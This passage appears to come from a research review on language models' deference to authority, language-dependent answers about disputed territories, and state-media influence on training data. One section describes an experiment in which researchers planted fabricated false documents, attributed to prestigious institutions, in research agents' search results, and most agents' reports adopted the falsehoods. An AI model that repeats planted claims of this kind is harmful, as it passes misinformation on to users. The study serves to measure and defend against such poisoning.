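Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied rank more directly. They added a line to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine saying that a certain person thought the answer was, for instance, B. In medicine, the person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. Across 11 models, wrong endorsements generally lowered accuracy more as the person's rank rose. The clearest case was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which got 54.3% of the medical questions right without an endorsement. A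 wrong endorsement from the first-year student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points, while one from the physician lowered it by 35.6 points and also made the model more confident in its answers.

Correct endorsements from the physician raised the same model's score by 38.1 points, compared with the 35.6-point loss from incorrect ones. If the physician is right on a share p of the questions, the expected change is 38.1p − 35.6(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds about 48%. Physicians are presumably right more often than that on exam questions, so the model benefits from deferring to them. A government might also be well above 48% across everything it publishes, yet fall below it on the few questions where the truth would embarrass it. A model that has learned to trust all of a government's statements equally will go wrong on those questions.

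Attributing a claim to a more prestigious source doesn't always make models more likely to accept it. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) presented four models with claims backed by sources of increasing prestige, up to the World Health Organization. On clearly false claims, more prestigious sources moved all four models slightly towards the falsehood. On absolutist claims, more prestigious sources moved the models further away from the claim, Llama 3.3 70B most of all. This may be because a sweeping statement seems out of character for the WHO, so its name makes the text more suspicious. If so, official backing helps most when the claim sounds like something officials would say.

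### False reports given to research agents

The experiments described so far gave a model one or two short texts. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use by testing research agents, systems that search repeatedly and write a long report, on 100 tasks. For each task they chose a false conclusion and generated documents supporting it, attributed to institutions of high, medium or low authority. They added these documents to the agents' search results and counted how many final reports endorsed the false conclusion.

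Without the false documents, no reports adopted the false conclusion. With documents from high-authority institutions, 61.0% of reports adopted it, compared with 57.7% for medium authority and 46.2% for low. These figures are averages over two open-source agents running on three models each. Google's Gemini Deep Research showed a much wider spread, at 54%, 46% and 8%. That test was less natural because the researchers had to supply the documents through the product's option for a user's own sources.

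In the open-source agents, the style of a document mattered more than the institution behind it. Reports adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of cases when the documents looked like academic papers, and in 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. This is hard to reconcile with *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, which found that models gave little weight to scientific references. The newer agents seem to respond to scholarly presentation, which would favour any ministry or company that publishes its case as a technical report.

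Extra documents made little difference to the open-source agents. One document misled 54.7% of their reports, and five misled 58.3%. Gemini's rate rose more, from 27% with one document to 54% with three. These results don't contradict the finding about repeated tables, because the documents were separate texts rather than exact copies and no equally direct account opposed them. They do suggest that a source needs little repetition when no comparable source disagrees with it.

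Five models with search access, including the three that ran the agents, had each classified every document as misleading when asked to check it, but the agents still accepted the documents' claims during a longer task. Instructing one of the agents to verify evidence lowered the rate at which it did so from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report worked better with some models, but the rate still ranged from 20% to 58%.

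Zhu and colleagues' result concerns institutional prestige in general, because they did not single out governments. Names from their pilot stage range from an "Institute for Advanced Fiscal Studies" at the top to a "Daily Wealth Watch Blog" at the bottom.

### Where deference improves the answers

In all these experiments, the researchers made the authority wrong on purpose, so the results show how much harm deference can do but not how often it does harm. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) looked at the benefits of deference. It first tested whether five models could judge the authority of 10,000 web domains, using link-based PageRank scores as the answer key. The models did fairly well from the domain name alone, and they associated ".gov" addresses with higher authority. Adding text from the page usually made their rankings of whole lists worse.

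They then collected 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each, deliberately mixing high-ranked and low-ranked sites. Given all ten pages, the models answered 51% to 58% of the questions correctly, little better than guessing. When a model first scored the pages' authority by their web addresses and then used only the top few, accuracy rose in every case, by 6 to 18 points. Qwen3 14B improved from 58.3% to 76.7% using just the top page. When it used the page most relevant to the question instead, its score fell to 51.7%.

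This is good evidence that an engine that ignored authority would do worse on many ordinary questions. It covers only part of the problem, though, because Yao and colleagues needed questions with a known yes-or-no answer and so had to leave out unsettled facts and disputes over what to call something. Using a mix of good and bad sites also almost guarantees that authority will look useful. The choice is harder when a credible ministry disagrees with a credible human-rights group, and filtering by PageRank would settle that disagreement by counting links. Even some official sites score low on PageRank because few pages link to them.

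### Swapping the names on real articles and products

Schuster and colleagues deliberately excluded the influence of publishers' reputations, but Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) used real publishers in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* For each of 3,855 events, they asked 12 models to choose among three news articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They then repeated the test with the outlets' names swapped, which noticeably changed the models' choices. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would still pick a right-leaning article if it carried one of those outlets' names. Telling the models not to be biased towards any source did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

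In other tests, the models' preferences did change with the subject. When the models chose between research papers with equivalent content, they picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics but 19% of the time for computer vision. A model could therefore, in principle, trust a ministry on passport rules and be warier of it on evictions, but this would take more than recognising that a medical journal is off topic for computer vision. A ministry is on topic when it writes about its own evictions, and the reason for caution is its interest in the outcome.

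Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models, so the small preferences of a model like Gemma 3 4B are probably a poor guide to commercial engines. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in the setting closest to a live engine. Twelve models searched the web themselves for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers identified the websites each model preferred or avoided by comparing results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list.

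The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only the cases where the model chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the model chose the worse item 68% of the time at the median. With the sites reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. When the model had no clear view of either site, it chose the worse item 19% of the time. The sites might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also swapped the site names on identical items. In shopping, an item was chosen 19 to 65 percentage points more often under a preferred site's name. The effect was smaller for hotels and papers.

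Choosing a product is very different from answering a disputed factual question, and none of these tests involved a disputed fact. But Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference can arise, through a mechanism that isn't specific to shopping. They trained three small models on pairs of products from invented shops, rewarding them for choosing the better product. When one shop supplied the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When it supplied the better product in only 20% of the pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. With an even split, they chose it close to 50% of the time. A model could learn to favour government pages in the same way if its training included many questions where the government page is best, such as those on tax deadlines and visa rules. It could then favour government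 pages even on questions where they are no better than the alternatives.

The models favoured certain shops more strongly when information was missing. When product listings left out the price, the models would justify choosing a preferred shop by saying that it was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by between 3 and 28 points. Telling the models that the shop's address had no bearing on the price changed almost nothing. If models treat disputed events similarly, a government's name will influence them most when outside evidence is scarcest, for instance when no investigator has been able to reach the site. In that case, giving the model another document will help more than telling it to ignore the name.

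## Answers about 251 disputed territories

A territorial dispute usually has a government on each side, so there are two official accounts, whereas a dispute between a ministry and a villagers' association has only one. Spain governs Ceuta, a city on the North African coast, and Morocco claims it. An engine that favoured official sources could give either country's position, and which one it gave might depend on the language of the question.

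### One question in several languages

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, tested whether language models name different owners for the same territory when asked in different languages. Their dataset, BorderLines, takes 251 territories from Wikipedia's list of current territorial disputes. For each one they wrote a multiple-choice question, such as "Is Ceuta a territory of A) Spain or B) Morocco?", and asked it in English and in the main language of each claimant, which gave about 720 questions in 49 languages. Because translation software can introduce bias, they translated an empty template and the place names separately and then combined them.

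In the researchers' example, when asked which country Ceuta belongs to, a model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic. They call this geopolitical bias, meaning a tendency to report geopolitical facts differently depending on the language of the question.

The study tested models that are now outdated: the first version of GPT-4, several GPT-3 models and some small open ones. All of them gave inconsistent answers. GPT-4 named the country in control 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63.2% of the time when asked in a rival claimant's language. When asked about Crimea, it answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, though in both languages it added that other countries do not recognise Russia's annexation.

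Those additions matter because the prompt required GPT-4 always to pick one of the claimants and to avoid saying "unknown". A good answer about Ceuta would be that Spain governs it and Morocco claims it, but the format doesn't allow that. The score also excludes any explanation after the choice, so a reader of the full answer might have learned more than the score reflects.

Li and colleagues also told GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper and to follow each territory's internationally recognised status. This halved the overall gap between the controller's language and its rivals', from 13.7 points to 6.9, but what GPT-4 treated as the neutral answer could evidently still depend on the language. On the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries regard as Syrian, GPT-4 had originally named Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic. As a peacekeeper, it still named Israel in Hebrew but named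 Syria in Arabic. The instruction also created a difference on Taiwan, where GPT-4 chose Beijing in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland and Taipei in the traditional characters used in Taiwan.

### Scoring the answers

The answer key comes from the same Wikipedia list. For 161 of the 251 territories, the list names a single controller, meaning the country with official authority. The other 90 count as "unknown".

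Factuality is the share of territories for which the answer to the English question matches the listed controller. Consistency is the share of pairs of answers about a territory that agree. In the Ceuta example, the English answer matches the listed controller, so factuality is 100%. The three answers form three pairs, and only the Spanish and English answers agree, so consistency is 33%.

The measure of geopolitical bias needs averages over many territories:

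bias = (C − R) / R

C is how often a model names a territory's listed controller when asked in that country's language. R is how often it names the same country when asked in a rival claimant's language. The bias score is (C − R) / R, so zero means that the language made no difference on average. Command-R, a Cohere model trained to work with retrieved text, had a C of 80.0% and an R of 61.0% when it answered from memory. Its bias was 19.0 / 61.0, or about 31%.

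Because the formula divides by R, the same gap produces a lower bias score in a model that names the controller more often. A gap of ten points gives a bias of 20% if R is 50%, but 12.5% if R is 80%. A model's score can therefore improve if it names the controller more often in every language, even if the gap between languages stays the same.

### Adding passages from Wikipedia

BorderLines tests only what a model learned in training. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) extends the dataset, under the name BordIRLines, by adding ten retrieved Wikipedia passages to each question, which is closer to how an answer engine works. For an Arabic question about Ceuta, the same-language condition provided only Arabic passages, while the multilingual condition used a search across Arabic, Spanish and English.

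Same-language passages lowered GPT-4o's consistency from 79.9 to 77.2 but raised Command-R's from 64.2 to 74.3. GPT-4o's answers were already fairly stable, and the passages may have pulled them towards whatever each language's Wikipedia emphasised. Command-R's answers varied so much without passages that even one-sided ones may have steadied them. Multilingual passages made both models more consistent, raising Command-R's score to 78.7.

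Command-R's bias fell from 28.7 without retrieval to 12.2 with same-language passages and 5.9 with multilingual ones. These are averages over ten runs. The paper's full results, which cover three more models, give slightly different values for the same settings:

| Bias score (%) | No retrieval | Same-language passages | Multilingual passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.3 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
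| Command-R | 31.2 | 12.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 24.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | −5.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 1B | 6.3 | 11.3 | 18.4 |
| Command-R 7B | 3.5 | 45.8 | 40.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that retrieval reliably reduces geopolitical bias, and it does for the first four models in the table, but not for the last two. Llama 3 1B named the controller little more often than random guessing would, so its low starting score reflects a lack of knowledge more than balance. Command-R 7B is a more serious exception. With same-language passages, it named the controller 17 points more often in the controller's language and 7 points less often in rivals' languages. Speakers on each side would therefore get their own side's answer more often, which is the risk with an engine that searches only in the reader's language.

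To test how much the passages themselves contribute, the researchers also swapped them between languages, so that a Spanish question about Ceuta might come with Arabic passages. Llama 3 8B's bias score went from 25.4 to −9.0, meaning that the model now named the controller more often when asked in a rival's language. GPT-4o mini's score also turned negative. GPT-4o's score stayed positive at 4.7, well below its 14.3 without retrieval. Wikipedia's articles differed enough between languages to cause these shifts, even though its editors aim for a neutral point of view in every language.

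A multilingual search doesn't guarantee that the answer will use sources in several languages, either. When the question was in English, 93.9% of the retrieved passages and 94.8% of those GPT-4o cited were also in English, so English speakers would get almost none of the benefit. For Korean questions, 54.7% of the retrieved passages were in Korean, but only 28.5% of the citations were to them. For questions in traditional Chinese, 34.1% of the retrieved passages were in that language, but 44.9% of the citations were to them.

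Wikipedia is also a mild source, because volunteers write it rather than governments. A live engine might retrieve much more partisan material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compares how Russian and Ukrainian state media cover Crimea. On the 2014 referendum, Russian outlets reported 96–97% support for "reunification", while Ukrainian outlets described an illegitimate annexation under Russian military pressure. These examples come from the outlets' English-language articles, so an engine that searched only in English could still find both. If retrieving same-language encyclopedia articles can change GPT-4o's answers, retrieving state media articles could presumably change them more, though BordIRLines did not test this.

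### The same passage, different owners

Vietnam, China, Taiwan, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei each claim some or all of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. In one of Li and colleagues' case studies, the search returned the same English passage for questions in every claimant's language. The passage is neutral. It lists the claimants in alphabetical order and gives the province or district each one assigns the islands to.

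An OpenAI model that had to choose an owner, cite passages and explain its choice drew different conclusions from this list depending on the language of the question. Asked in Vietnamese, it chose Vietnam and wrote that Vietnam's claims were well established and recognised in the country's own legal framework. Asked in simplified Chinese, it chose China and pointed out that China administers the islands through Sansha, in Hainan province. Asked in English, it also chose China and stated as fact that the islands "are part of Sansha, Hainan", which the passage reports only as China's claim.

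The other nine passages could differ between languages, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the shared passage. It does show a fault that a citation audit would miss. All three answers could link to a neutral encyclopedia article and cite no official source, yet each presents one government's position.

GPT-4o mini changed an answer on even less evidence. Without retrieved passages, it named China as the owner of disputed islands in the Yalu River, on the border with North Korea. With them, it switched to North Korea for the English question, although most of the passages were irrelevant and the rest were neutral.

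More consistent answers are not necessarily better. When GPT-4o had to pick an owner for the Spratlys without explaining its choice, it named Vietnam in four languages and China in both Chinese scripts. When it was given English passages, it named Vietnam in all six. Those answers are consistent, but they give readers one claimant's position on a question on which six governments disagree, and the largely neutral passages gave little reason to favour one.

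### What newer models do

Models have improved on some of these questions since 2023. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5, about 24 political issues. When asked "Who owns Crimea?", eight answered Ukraine and only the small Mistral 7B answered Russia. The researchers then added arguments for one or both sides, rephrased the question and translated it. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini still answered Ukraine every time, whereas GPT-4's answer had switched between Russia and Ukraine in 2023.

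Eight models sided with India over Kashmir, but seven of them gave the opposite answer to at least one of three English wordings of the question. An auditor who tried only one wording would have recorded a firm preference for India that barely exists. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models switched sides when the language changed in 36.7% of cases. When asked about islands in the Aegean, for example, GPT-4o mini supported Greece in Greek and Türkiye in Turkish.

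The models do not seem to favour whoever holds the land as a general rule. Russia controls the Kuril Islands, as it does Crimea, but seven of the nine models sided with Japan, which claims some of the Kurils. All nine sided with Greece in the Aegean, where Greece holds most of the islands. Only DeepSeek, the one Chinese model, answered that China's position in the South China Sea was justified. However, most of these questions were about which side was justified, and a model could answer without contradiction that Russia governs the Kurils and that Japan has the better claim.

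*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. In September 2026, Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 112 languages, how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. Ten statements were pro-Russian and ten were pro-Ukrainian, and four of the 20 were about Crimea. He subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, so a negative score means the model leaned towards Ukraine.

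The three models' combined score leaned towards Ukraine in every language, so changing the language no longer reversed the overall verdict on this subject, though it still weakened it considerably. The score was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −45.0 in Russian and −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Software translated the statements and checked the translations, so clumsy wording in a language like Sango could explain some of the variation. Russian and Ukrainian are better supported, so the 25-point gap between them is probably real. State media in the models' training data is one possible cause.

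Answers about the South China Sea show a similar effect. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), whose results now include models from 2026, all 11 models scored lower on China's maritime claims when asked in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek's model is at the low end of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.27 in English and 0.05 in Chinese.

Alali and colleagues, like Chupilkin, put their questions directly to the models without retrieval, so both sets of results show how a model leans before it reads the pages an engine finds. BordIRLines suggests that those pages can reverse a model's leaning. Answering from memory, GPT-4o mini said in English, Russian and Ukrainian that Crimea belongs to Russia. When given Wikipedia passages, it switched to Ukraine in all three languages. Most of the passages that took a side favoured Ukraine.

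### Possession as the answer key

GPT-4o mini's switch on Crimea would count as an improvement if the answer key were based on international recognition, but as a decline if it were based on who controls the territory.

The question "Is Ceuta a territory of Spain or Morocco?" combines two questions, who governs the city and who is entitled to it. Both countries agree that Spain governs Ceuta, so an answer that Morocco does is wrong. But Morocco disputes Spain's right to govern it. An answer key that lists the governing country answers the first question, but a Moroccan reader would see it as marking Spain's claim to the city as correct.

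This changes how one should read the best result in BordIRLines. When Command-R received multilingual passages, C fell from 80.0% to 76.8% and R rose from 61.0% to 72.3%. More than three-quarters of the narrowing between them came from the rise in R, which means that the model named the controller more often to speakers of rivals' languages. For Ceuta, that would mean telling more Arabic speakers that the city is Spanish. The answers became more accurate for readers who wanted to know who runs a territory, but for those who wanted to know whose claim is better, they moved towards the government in control, a shift that the score counts as a reduction in bias.

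Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They write that the disputes have "no ground-truth", and they call their basic score "concurrence" instead of accuracy. They also compared the May 2023 Wikipedia list with the August 2021 version. Of the 181 territories on both, 21 had different entries for the controller. In each case, one version had a country and the other had an entry that was counted as unknown, and the difference was due to an editor's decision.

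The preference for control also affects how people label the passages. Under the BordIRLines guidelines, annotators mark the example "Ceuta is a Moroccan city under Spanish sovereignty" as supporting Spain, because Spain currently controls Ceuta. Someone else could reasonably mark it as neutral or as supporting Morocco. When GPT-4o labelled passages by viewpoint, its labels agreed poorly with people's (an F1 score of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement), although they agreed fairly well on relevance. An auditor who wants to count the accounts that favour each side will face the same difficulty.

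Other answer keys use different rules for disputed territories. Wikidata, the database that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses to test what models know, lists Cape Plaka in Crimea under Ukraine, in line with international recognition. It also lists Loaita Cay, one of the Spratlys, under Vietnam, though China and the Philippines claim it too. The paper's remedy is to drop such a question or accept Wikidata's choice. According to *MetacouplingLLM* (2026), the World Bank's standard boundary maps omit 24 disputed areas. By default, that project fills the gaps with another dataset, Natural Earth, and assigns each area to the country that administers the largest part of it.

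The dataset behind an AI-generated map can determine which country a disputed territory appears in. *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, an opinion piece by the Ukrainian software engineer Dobrovolsky, describes asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to build a map or dashboard. All three drew Crimea as part of Russia. Dobrovolsky traced this to Natural Earth, a dataset that lists Russia as Crimea's sovereign but also gives Crimea's international code as a region of Ukraine. Natural Earth's published policy is to show who controls a territory, which would be enough to produce this map, although Dobrovolsky blames Russian propaganda. A model could therefore write that Crimea belongs to Ukraine but show it as part of Russia on an accompanying map, without retrieving any official Russian pages.

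A party to a dispute can also write the answer key. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in English and traditional Chinese. An answer passes only if it acknowledges Taiwan's sovereignty, and it fails if it contains phrases such as "province of China" or "One China principle". Read literally, the rule would fail an answer that used those phrases to explain Beijing's position accurately and attributed them to Beijing.

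Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, which seems too high. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 Max each had the same result on every question in both languages, with Llama passing nine out of ten and Qwen passing none, so at most 13 models can have differed between the languages. The figure of 15 appears to count every model without a perfect score. Some models did differ. DeepSeek Chat, for example, passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English. Ko suspects deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners. A simpler explanation is that traditional characters led the model towards text from Taiwan, much as they seem to have done when GPT-4 played the peacekeeper.

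MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group, asked six chatbots for the capital of Israel and criticised five for hedging, for example by noting that others dispute Jerusalem's status. By the standard for contested classifications, those five may have given the better answers. The safety rubric for *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, has criteria for avoiding attacks on any party, but also for affirming "the country's narrative" and its claims in territorial disputes. If two countries that use the model claim the same land, no single answer can affirm both narratives.

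A fairer test would ask separately who governs a territory, who claims it and which states recognise each claim. Both sides could usually accept the answers, and an engine that got all three right would give the reader most of the undisputed facts. The test would still cover only claims by governments, because BorderLines includes a dispute only if at least two countries are parties to it. This leaves out an Indigenous nation's claim against the state that governs it.

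Google Maps shows different maps to users in different countries. In a statement carried by SpaceDaily, the company said that users outside Morocco see Western Sahara, which Morocco largely controls, with a dotted line for its disputed border, while users inside Morocco do not see Western Sahara. An answer engine with the same policy would give each reader the position of the government of the country they are in, and a test run from one country would not detect this.

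## State-controlled media in training data

The models that Chupilkin questioned leaned less towards Ukraine in Russian than in Ukrainian, and one suspected reason is state media in their training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six linked studies that tested for this kind of influence, five of them about China.

The ideal experiment would train a commercial model twice, with and without state media in its data, and compare the answers. Outsiders don't know how the companies train their models and couldn't afford to repeat the training, so the researchers split the causal claim into four parts they could test: the kind of data models learn from contains state text, commercial models have learned that text, learning it changes a model's answers, and commercial models' answers differ in the way one would then expect. They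 concede that no single study is decisive.

They study state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a state scripts or curates, wherever it appears. They avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it as a political insult.

### Copied text in a public dataset

The first study searched CulturaX, a public training dataset built from the web archive Common Crawl. The researchers compared CulturaX's 189 million Chinese-language documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to central government scripts, and with about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries approved news.

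To find copying, they listed every run of five words in each document and measured the overlap with cosine similarity, the same formula that embedding search uses. If no run repeats within a document, the formula reduces to:

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in A × runs in B)

A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. For example, a script with 100 runs and a web page with 400 would score exactly 0.2 if they had 40 in common. A page could therefore match without being a reprint, and most matched pages contained only some overlapping passages. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

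About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, while for documents about football or the weather it was close to the average. According to the paper, the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one. That comparison is a little unfair, because it compares copied text from anywhere on the web with the pages of one website. When the researchers looked for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was still about 12 to one.

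A match shows shared wording, but not necessarily shared opinion. A blog post that quoted a party communiqué at length to mock it would also match. Such pages are probably rare on a censored web, but the study doesn't count them separately.

### Official wording at unofficial addresses

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese documents. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since the researchers' list of 3,383 news sites can't be complete, but most of the copies still seem to be on other sites. The ten sites with the most matches include the State Council's own site and Xinhua, the state news agency, but also a biotechnology company, a site for reading novels and a machine manufacturer. Together these ten hold only about 21,000 of the 3.1 million matches.

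Waight and colleagues suggest that official language enters training data in two ways. Newspapers have to print official scripts, which web crawlers then collect. Probably more often, other people reuse standard official phrases and spread them across the Chinese internet.

Measuring official influence by web address misses much of it. Chinese government and court addresses supplied 1.65% of the Chinese documents, and matched text on sites that are neither government nor news adds roughly another 1.4%. A count of government addresses would therefore find little more than half of the combined total. A citation audit would likewise count the machine manufacturer's page as a company source, even if the relevant paragraph came from a government script.

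Copying also removes the source label, which readers need. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, a government label made models more likely to accept a claim. Official text loses that advantage without its label, but readers also lose a cue that might make them suspicious of a government describing its own conduct. Brandon Stewart, one of the paper's authors, told Princeton SPIA in *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger."

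Training on a page slightly changes a model's internal numbers but leaves no record of where the change came from. If the model later repeats an official phrase from memory, it has no source to cite, so a citation audit cannot count it.

### Evidence that commercial models learned the phrases

Unlike CulturaX, the data behind ChatGPT and Claude is not public, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models' output. Models can sometimes reproduce text from their training, especially text that appeared many times. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases characteristic of state-coordinated media and 1,000 characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the models' continuations with the real endings.

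The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general phrases. The test for a correct completion was fairly loose, allowing up to 40% of the characters to differ. About half of the completions still counted when the limit was 20%.

An obvious objection is that official language is so formulaic that a model could guess the endings without having seen them. The researchers checked this by measuring the entropy of each ten-word opening in a sample of CulturaX:

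H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of cases in which the opening leads to ending x. H is zero if there is only one ending and grows as the endings become more varied. The median H was 0.84 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the general ones, which included copyright notices and other website boilerplate. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, yet the models completed them at least as often. The models also reproduced some three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely reprinted scripts, which guessing is even less likely to explain.

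So commercial models were very probably trained on state-coordinated text. The test can't show how much of it was in their training data, or whether it affected their answers to other questions.

### Training a small model on scripted news

In the third study, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose original training data included very little Chinese, on Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained a third on ordinary CulturaX pages, after removing those that matched state text. They then gave all the versions the same short training in following instructions, mostly in English.

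The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets of documents also made the model's answers more favourable, but less so.

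The comparison between the sets matters more than the 80%, because the language alone could explain the result if any Chinese text had the same effect. Scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on similar subjects, which suggests that the scripting itself matters. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. Single answers are noisy, though. When asked about local elections, the version trained on ordinary pages described them as fair and wrongly called China's electoral system multi-party.

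One of the paper's referees objected that commercial models learn from a huge range of text, including neutral and critical material, whereas this small model was trained on a high concentration of scripted news. Waight and colleagues largely accept this, and add that the news came late in their model's training, when examples probably have more influence. A repeat with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, but the effect shrank when the instruction training was in Chinese. The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed ChatGPT's. The 80% figure measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

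Training on scripted news changed answers most when the question was in Chinese. The effect was also strong in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and weaker in languages with less overlap, including English. This gave the researchers a prediction they could test on commercial models without seeing the training data.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media, they should answer questions about Chinese politics more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 about leaders, institutions and political systems in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the answers in pairs, with both answers shown in the same language so that they couldn't tell which one came from the Chinese prompt. They found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3%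 of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

More capable models were evidently no less affected. With a language model as the judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4o showed a larger gap (84.0%) than the older GPT-3.5 (72.6%).

The same referee thought these results unsurprising, since models reflect their training data and earlier papers had reported similar differences between languages. Waight and colleagues replied that the outcome was less obvious than it looks, because models share much of their internal machinery across languages and developers train them further to behave in approved ways, and either could have erased the difference.

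The fifth study used questions written by real people instead of the researchers and found the same pattern. It drew 822 prompts from logged ChatGPT conversations and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. In a sample of 98 conversations about Chinese politics, users asked for information or an opinion in only 29, while in 46 they wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work. In those 46 cases, users could end up circulating official wording under their own names.

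However, the score measures favourability, not accuracy, and many of the questions, such as whether someone is a good leader, have no factual answer. The score also only compares the Chinese answers with the English ones, so it would rise if the English answers were unfairly hostile. A model could criticise the Chinese government in both languages and still score 100%, as long as its Chinese answers were always milder. The results mainly show differences in framing and in disputes over what to call something, such as whether China is a democracy, and give little evidence of whether a model will repeat a false denial.

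### Press freedom in 37 countries

China could be a special case because its media system is unusually large and well organised. The sixth study therefore covered 37 countries, from Turkmenistan to Norway, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. A country's own media are more likely to have supplied much of the political text in such a language. The researchers asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom scores.

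Answers in the national language tended to be more favourable, relative to those in English, the less free the country's press was. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly less favourable. The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders than for those about countries and institutions, especially with the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

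The researchers tested several other explanations. The pattern largely disappeared when they asked about the United States and China instead, which suggests that the models are not just more positive about everything in some languages. The pattern held with Spanish as the comparison language, and with Chinese for three of the four models, which counts against the idea that it comes from English-language text being biased in favour of free countries. It also held with other measures of media freedom, although it was weaker for a measure of governments' technical capacity to censor the internet. That capacity does not always match media freedom. Haiti, for example, has little capacity to censor but also fairly limited media freedom.

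### Rival explanations that survive

Ordinary opinion is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. People writing in Chinese may view China more favourably than people writing in English do, with or without government scripts. The Llama experiment suggests that this explains part of the difference, since even ordinary Chinese pages made the model more favourable towards China. But the state also influences those pages, because censors remove criticism before a crawler can collect it, and no one has a sample of the Chinese web as it would be without censorship.

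The pattern across countries could also partly reflect journalism in countries with freer media. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition between news outlets can increase demand for negative news. If so, critical journalism in places like Norway, rather than state media in places like Turkmenistan, would explain part of the relationship. Press freedom also tends to go with wealth and the amount of text available online, and developers may put less work into correcting a model's answers in Turkmen than in Norwegian. The checks on other countries make a general language effect less likely, but they can't rule out everything else that varies with press freedom.

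Waight and colleagues argue that state media control accounts for all six results better than any rival explanation. They seem right that such control influences AI models. Text by patriotic writers could account for the gap between Chinese and English answers, but not for why scripted news changed Llama's answers more than other state-controlled news did. How much state media control influences commercial models is much less certain, because the only study that manipulated the training data used small models.

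### The results on newer models

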